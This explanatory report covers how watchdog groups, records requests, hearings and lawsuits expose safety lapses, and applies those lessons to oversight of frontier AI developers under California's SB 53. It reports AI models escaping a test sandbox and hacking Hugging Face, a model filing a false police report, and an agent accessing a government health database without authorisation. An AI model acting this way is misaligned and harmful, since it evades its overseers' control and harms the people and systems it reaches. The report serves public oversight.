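# How Outside Watchdog Groups Expose Safety Lapses, and What AI Monitors Can Learn from Them

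## What watchdog groups do and why lapses surface through them

A watchdog group is a non-governmental body that monitors an industry from outside and publishes what it finds, but has no power to compel answers. One example was the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin, Texas, that followed research on biological weapons. In 2007 it obtained records showing that Texas A&M University had broken the rules by not telling federal officials about a laboratory worker's infection with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. Other groups have done similar work on nuclear plants, drug companies and chemical makers, and in the past few years a handful have begun to monitor the companies that build the most capable AI models.

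Much of what these groups publish starts with an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or official who knows the operator directly. It often relies on an insider document, which is a record that a company or agency made for its own use and not for the public, whether a court released it or an employee leaked it. The groups look for safety lapses. A safety lapse is a failure to follow a safety rule, keep a promised safeguard or report an incident as required, whether or not harm followed. The public would learn of an explosion at a chemical plant without a watchdog, but if a plant skips its valve inspections for six years and nothing explodes, people outside can't tell it from a plant that did them.

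### Why operators and regulators do not disclose

An operator that reports its own safety lapse faces immediate fines, delays, lawsuits or a lower share price, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If nobody was hurt, an operator that stays silent faces no penalty unless somebody else finds out. Regulators may not find out, because they learn most of what they know about a plant from the company that runs it, and an agency that approved the plant has reason to hope the approval was sound.

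Reporting laws cover only the incidents they define as reportable. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. Only days later did OpenAI connect the attack with its own testing and say so publicly. It did so even though California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January, did not require it to tell the state. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed containment failures, but KQED pointed out that other developers may have had failures they did not disclose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, defended it in July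 as a strong law, but by September he spoke of a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Inspectors could fill in what operators leave out if there were enough of them and they visited often. In the 1980s, Australian nursing-home inspectors would negotiate a plan of corrections with a home, check on it over the next month or two, and then stay away for a year or more. Fines for water pollution in Britain at the time were so small that inspectors preferred to warn companies about the humiliation of going to court and the bad publicity. California has not set up even this much inspection for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which must review what developers submit, but the act gives it no power to enter a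 company or test a model.

### Who brings corporate fraud to light

The best-known count of who exposes corporate wrongdoing concerns fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) is based on securities class actions, which lawyers file on behalf of shareholders after bad news lowers a company's share price. Law firms file these suits almost automatically, so the sample should miss few frauds that matter to investors. The larger worry is that it includes frivolous suits. From 2,171 suits filed between 1996 and 2004, the researchers kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and several other kinds of weak or unrelated claim. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all settled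 without an admission of guilt, so strictly they are alleged frauds.

For each case, the authors found about 800 press articles and used them to look for whoever had first exposed the scandal. This was often not the person whom newspapers later called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually associated with the scandal. A research assistant and at least one author coded each case separately, and the authors recoded every case a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 percent in the two days around the dates they had picked.

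In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself brought the fraud out, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide like this:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
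| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two bodies with a legal mandate to catch false accounts, together found fewer than one in five cases. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24 percent, presumably because a reporter gains more from a large scandal than from a small one.

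Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to access. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. Two of their examples come close to safety: an employee of the power company Northeast Utilities encountered misconduct by managers while trying to maintain operating standards, and a regulator discovered securities fraud at Schein Pharmaceutical while using powers unrelated to finance. Access to inside information made a given party 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud, although the effect disappeared when the researchers weighted cases by size.

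Financial rewards mattered too. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. In healthcare, where such claims are common, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

Most people who speak up suffer for it. Of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, 82 percent involved an allegation that the company had fired the person, forced them out or changed their duties significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost the account within the year or shortly after, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. The legal changes of 2002 had uneven results. After a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding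 fraud, their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. The study found no sign that the new federal protection for whistleblowers had any effect.

The point about access probably applies to safety too, since a maintenance engineer is about as well placed to notice a skipped inspection as a bookkeeper is to notice a false invoice. The percentages don't carry over, because the fraud sample could be built only from large frauds that moved a share price and drew a lawsuit once exposed, and a safety lapse that hurt nobody may do neither. Even for fraud, the sample includes only cases that somebody caught, and none that companies corrected quietly before the public heard. Short sellers and reward-seekers also have less to gain from a missed safety test than from a false balance sheet, so employees, reporters and regulators would likely account for a larger share of exposed safety lapses than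 of exposed frauds.

The study is also limited as an argument for watchdog groups because no such group is among its six main detectors. It is good evidence that official monitors miss a great deal and that people with inside knowledge find it, but any evidence that nonprofit organisations add something has to come from the cases themselves. The coding also hides some of the cooperation that watchdog work depends on. Where a newspaper named no source, the study credits the newspaper, while acknowledging that an employee may have secretly tipped it off.

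### Fire alarms and a third seat at the table

Political scientists have asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little effort supervising federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that critics were looking for the wrong kind of supervision. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy, and legislators step in when somebody raises the alarm. They argued that Congress prefers alarms for good reason. Patrols spend time on agencies that have done nothing wrong and, because they only sample, still miss violations that hurt people. With alarms, the affected people do the searching, largely at their own expense.

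The theory concerns agencies, but it fits companies well enough to explain why a regulator with few staff might be content to wait for complaints. It also depends on someone being in a position to notice the problem. People who live beside a laboratory cannot complain about an infection they never heard of. To catch hidden lapses, a fire-alarm system needs people who actively look for them, and it needs to give those people information to examine.

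*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from a dilemma about inspectors. When the same inspector deals with the same firm year after year, each can reward the other's good behaviour and punish the bad, and they tend to settle into cooperation, in which the firm mostly complies and the inspector seldom prosecutes. But the same familiarity makes it easier for the firm to capture the inspector, so that leniency continues after compliance has stopped. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found fewer prosecutions where the same staff dealt with a small number of firms in one industry and many of those staff had come from that industry. Healthy cooperation and capture would explain this finding equally well. Rotating inspectors protects against capture but also destroys the cooperation.

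Their way out is to add a third party. Under tripartism a public-interest group receives

- all the information that the regulator has,
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

A watchdog group can act against a firm directly or challenge a regulator that let the firm off. In workplace safety, for example, reforms in most Australian states moved toward letting elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report and pursue enforcement if the inspector did not.

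Companies can capture the watchdog group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that rival groups should have access to the same information and be ready to replace it, so that a group that becomes lenient risks losing its seat. This requires several competent groups with money. They called their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds.

### What AI developers must publish

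A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two kinds of document matter most to anyone monitoring these companies. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A reader can then check the system card against the framework.

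Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. The California Legislature then made publication mandatory and, more importantly for outsiders, required large developers to follow the policies they publish. The act covers any "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

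| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it, review it yearly, and explain any material change within 30 days | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; a system card can serve | All frontier developers | The public |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large frontier developers | The public |
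| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services; from 2027 the public gets a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information |

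The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a weapons attack or an escape from control. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, and loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

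A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false or misleading statement about these risks, or breaks its own framework. For a company just large enough to qualify, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million in an earlier draft, narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure.

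According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois are the other states with laws of this type. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which companies are trusted to choose their own safety practices and public bodies verify the results. They want California to strengthen the verification, including how information about serious incidents reaches the government.

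SB 53 gives AI watchdog groups none of the three rights that tripartism calls for. They do not get the regulator's information, because the act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from California's public-records law. They have no right to take part when the state deals with a developer. They also cannot sue to enforce the publication duties, since only the Attorney General can bring an action for the penalty. They can read the published documents and, like any member of the public, use a form to report a critical safety incident, which the Office of Emergency Services may review but does not have to. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a model falls under the act, because usually only the developer knows how much computing went into it. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to consider that difficulty when it recommends new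 definitions.

### Who monitors the developers

The outside groups that scrutinize AI developers do four different jobs, and people who complain that a group has failed are often judging it by a job it wasn't doing.

- Monitors compare what developers do with what they promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded, is the most active on SB 53; in September 2026 it accused OpenAI of violating the act, while OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on their safety practices.
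- Advocates and litigators try to change the rules or get courts and officials to apply them. Encode campaigns for AI legislation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) does legal work on risks from new technology. Public Citizen, the consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, brings decades of experience from other industries.
- Insider-support groups help people who are considering whether to speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative advises employees of AI companies, and Psst offers a secure place to deposit information together with legal help.
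- Evaluators work on the models and the safety claims themselves, often with the developer's cooperation. METR measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' assessments of risk. Redwood Research studies how to keep a model under control even if it is working against its developer.

Some organisations do more than one of these jobs. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy and also grades companies. KQED reported that its latest index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Encode helped bring about SB 53 and also comments on whether the law is adequate. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Encode as one of the bill's three sources. METR and Redwood Research act as third-party evaluators when they work inside a developer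 on agreed terms. They then have access that the Midas Project lacks, but the developer can decline to renew it. Their position is then similar to that of the auditors in the fraud study, half of whom lost the client they exposed.

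## Getting records through information law, courts and hearings

A watchdog group cannot compel answers itself, but it can sometimes get them through a body that can. Information laws require public bodies to give records to anyone who asks. A party to an official hearing may be able to demand papers and question witnesses under oath, and a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to make a company open its files. Information law does not apply to private AI developers, so the groups that monitor them depend on the courts far more than the Sunshine Project did.

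### How a public-records request works

A public-records request is a legal demand for documents that a public body holds. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers the executive branch. It does not cover Congress or the courts, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources*, but anyone who registers and pays a fee can read federal court records online through PACER. State laws cover state and local bodies, including public universities. Private companies are almost entirely exempt. A guide by the House Oversight Democrats lists only one that is subject to FOIA, the passenger railway Amtrak. A group that wants a company's documents therefore has to find a public body that holds copies, such as a regulator or a funder.

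A request has to describe records closely enough for an official to find them. For example, "inspection reports on this laboratory from 2024 to 2026" is specific enough, unlike "everything about safety." FOIA Wiki's *Making a FOIA Request* also suggests asking first for records the agency has already released to someone else, because those come faster.

The agency then searches and decides whether any of nine exemptions covers the records it finds. According to FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*, it should also consider whether release would cause foreseeable harm. It generally has 20 working days to reply, with extensions for unusual circumstances. A requester who is refused or gets no substantive reply can appeal within the agency, as the National Law Review sets out, and then sue.

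In practice the wait can be much longer. *Sometimes the Silence Can Be Like the Thunder* (Lurie and Zieve, 2006) reports that in 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 25 days to handle simple requests and 325 days to handle complex ones, which involve many pages or likely deletions. Watchdog groups mostly make complex requests. The FDA granted two-thirds of requests in full that year, but it expedited none on grounds of urgency and ended the year with 16,671 still waiting.

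### The trade-secret exemption

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and other privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside party. An agency can withhold a trade secret without further argument, but it must show that any other information is confidential.

In February 1979 Public Citizen's Health Research Group asked the FDA for reports of complications from intraocular lenses, which surgeons implant in the eye after removing a cataract. Manufacturers were selling the lenses while still studying their safety. The FDA refused to release several thousand reports of adverse reactions, along with other records, on the grounds that they were trade secrets. It used a definition from private law, under which a trade secret can be any compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. Read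 strictly, this definition covers nearly all unpublished safety data.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*. Judge Edwards (1983) defined a trade secret for FOIA purposes as "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that somebody uses to make or process goods for trade, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information has to relate directly to production, so a report that a lens patient's eye became inflamed would not qualify.

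Edwards rejected the broad definition for two main reasons. First, if every useful piece of business information is a trade secret, the exemption's other category is empty, and the government's lawyer could not give the judges a single example of what it would still cover. Second, the broad definition came from disputes over employees who leave with a company's secrets, where nobody has to consider the public's interest in health data. The Department of Justice called the decision a "sharp departure" from what courts had almost universally accepted.

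The ruling only removed an automatic bar to releasing safety files. After 1983, anyone who wanted to keep a file secret had to show that its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, which the court defined as harm from competitors using the information. Embarrassment over safety violations did not count. Still, most of the lens records stayed secret. The manufacturers submitted a long expert report on competitive harm, Public Citizen failed to answer it with evidence in the proper form, and the court sent only seven documents back for reconsideration.

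Public Citizen's later suits had mixed results, according to Lurie and Zieve, who both worked there.

- Fialuridine, an experimental hepatitis drug, killed five patients in a trial. Public Citizen asked for the test records and lost, because the court accepted that they could save competitors time and money.
- The FDA had required a study of a dangerous side effect of the diabetes drug Glucophage. Public Citizen wanted the study's design. Two independent experts told the court that release would not harm the manufacturer, and the court ordered it. After two more lawsuits the FDA began to release such designs on request.
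- The FDA approved the painkiller Bextra in 2001 but rejected it for acute pain. At the request of the manufacturer, Pfizer, it removed its reviewers' comments on acute pain from its website. Researchers whom Pfizer sponsored then published an article promoting the drug for that very use, and sales rose 60 percent in three months. Public Citizen sued in 2004, and the FDA released most of the material. It showed a higher risk of serious blood clots in patients having heart bypass surgery.

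In the fialuridine case and others like it, the courts refused to weigh the information's value to patients against the harm to the company, because they read Exemption 4 as not allowing it.

In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold commercial information. It held, six to three, that such information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). A company no longer has to show substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the decision overturned more than forty years of precedent, and Logan (2020), in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, expected it to make secrecy substantially easier to justify. The 1983 definition of a trade secret still helps requesters,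 but a company whose information falls outside that definition can now more easily claim that it is confidential. Exemption 4 has never covered information the government itself produces, so an inspector's own findings are usually a better target than data a company submitted.

### The infections at Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project relied mainly on state law and a condition attached to federal grants. Under that condition, institutions that take certain research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have a biosafety committee and give the public its minutes on request. The group's director, Edward Hammond, testified that it had filed more than 1,000 requests for laboratory records by October 2007 (*Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, 2007). The group began looking into Texas A&M while reviewing laboratories competing to host a new national biodefense centre, according to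 CIDRAP News (*CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, 2007).

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at the university helped with an experiment that exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*, and then cleaned the chamber. She had long experience with tuberculosis but no training in *Brucella*, which can enter through the eyes, and her protective glasses did not fit tightly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates work with *Brucella* and other "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten the public. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days after the experiment. They noted 47 departures from the rules but could not have known about the infection, because the researcher had not yet noticed it herself. Her doctor first diagnosed flu. In April a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis, and she told the university.

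The university had to report the infection to the CDC immediately and file a form within seven days, but it did neither. That April, a hospital told the university that three workers in another laboratory had tested positive for the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not report this either. In November 2006, auditors from the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, visited and asked whether any laboratory worker had been exposed to a select agent. Every key official who knew about the incidents was in the room, and none of them mentioned any.

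The Sunshine Project's requests for records went back to at least October 2006. Texas law was unusually helpful because a public body that wants to withhold records must ask the state attorney general for a ruling by a set deadline, and if it is late, the law presumes the records public. The Attorney General of Texas' *OR2007-01189* (2007) dealt with one of Hammond's requests about particular research. The university admitted missing the deadline but argued that some pages would reveal where it kept dangerous agents. The attorney general's office let it withhold specific locations and some personal details, subject to privacy law on student records, and ordered it to release the rest.

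Hammond also asked for the university's accident records and received one page. Several months of letters followed, and the local district attorney, who enforces the records law, became involved. The university eventually released about 3,000 pages.

The decisive record, a set of e-mails, came out late on 10 April 2007. According to Hammond, quoted in Ross (2007), *Student Gets Brucella During Bioweapons Experiment*, the e-mails showed officials discussing the federal requirement to report the infection. The university notified the CDC that same day, about a year late. To prove a failure to report, a group has to show that the institution knew by a certain date and filed nothing. The e-mails established what the officials knew, and the late filing confirmed that there had been no earlier one.

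The GAO wrote that the group found the lapse "by chance", in unrelated papers it had obtained under the federal act, but the attorney general's ruling and Hammond's testimony both point to the Texas act. The difference matters because a federal agency and a state university both held records of the same events, and only the university had to release them. Hammond testified that the CDC refused every request about select agents and would not confirm that its report on Texas A&M existed, even after the *Dallas Morning News* had posted it on its website.

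On 25 June the group received records of the hospital's call about Q fever, dated 3 April 2006. The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again* (2007) accused the university of covering up three infections "up until now". That was probably too strong, because according to the GAO, CDC inspectors had already come across the test results in April 2007 and the university had filed a report on 24 April. But a CDC spokesman told the Dallas Morning News (2007) in late June that the agency had received no documentation on the case. Whichever account is right, the university had stayed silent for a year. It said that none of the three workers fell ill and that it had believed it needed to report only confirmed illness. CDC officials disagreed, but they also told the GAO that the definition of an exposure needed clarifying.

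The e-mails had proved one missing report, and the CDC inspection they prompted found most of the other problems. The CDC inspected in mid-April and stopped the *Brucella* work on 20 April. On 30 June it suspended all work with select agents at the university, the first time it had issued so broad an order, and in July it sent 18 investigators. *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (CIDRAP News, 2007) summarises their report, which listed missing vials, unapproved experiments and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents. Blood tests pointed to possible Q fever exposure in 17 percent of the people who had been in the laboratories that studied it, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007).

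In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty so far for breaking the select-agent rules. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the government counted more than a dozen violations and could have asked for $500,000 for each. The university settled without admitting liability, according to the HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the health department's own record of penalties. Hammond thought the publicity had hurt the university more than the fine. The Sunshine Project had already closed on 1 February for lack of money, according to CIDRAP News' *Biodefense research watchdog group disbands* (2008), which also reports that some experts thought the group had overstated the risks in other cases.

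Other Texas laboratories seem to have taken notice. Hammond found at least seven reports to the CDC from Texas in 2007. Two universities sent him reports, all dated after the Texas A&M story, and said they had no record of earlier incidents.

He got much less from private companies. In November 2006 he complained to the NIH about 40 private-sector biosafety committees that had refused to release their minutes. Eight companies then released some minutes, while seventeen withdrew their committees from the NIH's register and released none.

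### Evidence from hearings

An official hearing can bring out documents that an agency would not release on request, and it can make the people who wrote them explain them. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, used a hearing to challenge the safety of American nuclear reactors.

A reactor's emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the fuel with water if a main pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, issued interim rules in June 1971. Local opponents kept raising the problem in licensing cases, so the AEC moved the question into a single national hearing, which ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973.

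Henry Kendall, a physicist, prepared much of the technical case for the citizen groups that took part. Daniel Ford, a young economist who was not a lawyer, cross-examined witnesses from the AEC and the reactor manufacturers. He had internal AEC papers showing that some of the agency's own specialists doubted the calculations behind the rules. In a memo of June 1971, two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that the performance of the cooling systems was too uncertain to give a clear basis for licensing. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which worked for the AEC, admitted similar doubts under questioning.

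The agency could have dismissed a leaked memo as one employee's opinion, but that was harder to do when a critic could ask the employee's colleagues under oath whether they agreed. Their answers went into a public transcript of more than 20,000 pages, where reporters and members of Congress could use them.

In December 1973 the AEC tightened its rules. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. It kept licensing new reactors, although the Union of Concerned Scientists had demanded that it stop. The work had taken Ford and Kendall most of two years and was possible only because the AEC had chosen to hold a hearing with cross-examination. SB 53 gives outsiders no similar hearing. Legislative committees can call AI executives to testify, but the legislators choose the questions.

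### Evidence from lawsuits

People can use a lawsuit to obtain records that no public body has ever held. During a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

Wilbur Tennant, a farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, believed that waste from a DuPont landfill was killing his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company in 1999 and came across a mention of PFOA, a chemical that DuPont called C8 and used to make Teflon. When DuPont resisted handing over its files on the chemical, Bilott obtained a court order and received more than 110,000 pages, some half a century old. They showed that DuPont had evidence in 1981 that C8 passed from a pregnant worker to her unborn child, and that it found the chemical in local drinking water in 1984.

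In March 2001 Bilott sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other authorities a 972-page submission that drew on these documents. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from sharing his findings with the government, but the court refused. If the court had agreed, the evidence might have stayed in Bilott's office, since Tennant settled his case that year.

In April 2003 the Environmental Working Group, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, petitioned the EPA to investigate whether DuPont had broken federal law by keeping the 1981 results to itself. The law requires a company to tell the agency at once when it learns that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. The petition did not require the EPA to decide how dangerous C8 was, which would have taken years. The agency filed a complaint in July 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to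 pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. It was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained.

As at Texas A&M, the proof was a dated internal record of something the institution had a duty to report.

### What information law reaches in AI

An equivalent record at an AI developer might be a message showing when staff first learned of an incident, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report one. Nobody can request that message under an information law. Several governments now receive reports from developers, but most of what they receive is confidential.

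| Record | Who receives it | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and internal-use assessments under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only the anonymised yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| Serious incident report under the EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication; officials must protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
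| Summary of the data used to train a model, under the EU AI Act | The public | The whole summary |
| Information on the US government's model-testing framework | Federal agencies | The administration was refusing to release it in November 2026 |

As KQED points out, California requires companies to disclose when hackers have broken into their systems, but no law in force requires an AI developer to tell the public that a model has escaped. The yearly summary will give outsiders a total to compare with the incidents they know about, but it will not name companies, so it cannot show whether a particular developer reported a particular event.

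In Europe, the incident duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. EU residents can also request documents from the Commission under a 2001 regulation. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. American courts do not weigh the public interest in this way under Exemption 4, so in principle a request for an AI incident report has a better chance with the Commission than with a US agency. It is uncertain how the Commission would weigh the public interest against commercial interests.

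The US government's framework for testing models before release is voluntary for developers. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose information about it. A FOIA lawsuit could challenge a refusal, but test data that developers supply in confidence resemble the kind of information the Supreme Court protected in 2019. The government would find it harder to withhold its own written procedures and the results of tests it runs itself as a company's secrets, though it could try other exemptions, such as those for internal deliberations and national security.

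Hammond's experience suggests seeking the same information from an organization that guards it less closely. State agencies and public universities buy AI systems, sign research agreements with developers and write to them when something goes wrong. SB 53's exemptions do not cover a state university's contract with OpenAI or its e-mails about a fault in the product, although the university could still claim that parts of them are trade secrets. Such records will contain more about how a model behaves in use than about the developer's own tests.

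### Court records on AI developers

So far, litigation has released more internal material about OpenAI than any information law. Elon Musk, who helped found the company, has been suing it since 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The filings include emails among the founders about money and control, and sworn testimony that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave in October 2025. Sutskever described a memo that no outsider could have requested through information law. He had written the 52-page document for the board's independent directors, and it accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying".

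Musk, who runs a competing AI business, had his own reasons for suing OpenAI. His claims depended on promises and control, so his lawyers looked for evidence about those, and the case revealed much less about whether OpenAI skipped a safety test. A watchdog group that relies on someone else's lawsuit gets evidence on the issues the parties chose to contest, which may not be the ones the group is investigating.

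Outside groups can also organize records that are already public. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*, a compilation of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture. It draws mainly on public material, including court filings, press reports and statements by former employees. Readers can follow a promise across several years in one place and check the source of each claim. But several of the articles it collects may rely on the same few people, so a repeated claim can seem better confirmed than it is.

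On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the groups want to block the companies' development of AI models. The title of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

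The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for a court order rather than damages. The groups allege that the companies keep making their systems more powerful while knowing they have no reliable way to control them. As evidence they cite OpenAI's escaped agents of July 2026, and press reports that developers were investigating dozens, and later thousands, of similar events. In one, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The groups also quote the companies' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover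 a catastrophic AI incident.

These opening allegations come from newspapers, company statements and securities filings, which show what the companies have admitted and what reporters have found. Discovery could reveal what managers knew and when. The groups could ask for incident logs, the internal investigations behind the press reports, and the messages that show when OpenAI learned of the July escape. They could also ask each company for its copies of the assessments it sends to California. The state does not have to release those assessments under the public-records law, but that exemption does not by itself protect a company from having to produce them in a lawsuit.

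On 5 December, 23 days after the case was filed, none of the companies yet had to respond, because a defendant in California has 30 days from receiving the complaint. They will probably argue that the groups have no right to sue, since the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it spent staff time responding to the practice it objects to. The companies may also argue that a judge should not decide whether an industry may continue its research. The groups can start demanding documents ten days after serving the complaint, but the companies can ask the court to postpone discovery until it has ruled on these objections.

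Even if the groups obtain the papers, they may not be able to publish them. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents under a protective order, which limits who may see or use them. Anyone who breaks such an order, as happened with Eli Lilly's documents on the drug Zyprexa, faces penalties. Papers filed to support arguments on the main issues are easier to see, because under California's court rules they are presumed open unless a judge finds an overriding reason to seal them. Companies can also use discovery to demand records from their critics, as OpenAI has already done by subpoenaing nonprofits.

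Lawsuits are also slow. More than six years passed between Tennant's suit and DuPont's settlement with the EPA, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year.

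## Working with insiders

A lawsuit may take years to uncover an internal message that an employee could show a watchdog group the same evening. The employee carries most of the risk, and if the group handles the contact badly, that person can lose their career and the group can lose the evidence. Three American organisations have worked with whistleblowers for decades: the Government Accountability Project (GAP), which had represented or advised more than 8,000 of them by 2019; the Project On Government Oversight (POGO); and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). The procedure below draws on two guides: GAP's *Working with Whistleblowers* (2019), written for advocacy groups, and *Caught Between Conscience & Career* by Devine, Jones and colleagues (2021), which all three organisations produced for employees.

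### From first contact to publication

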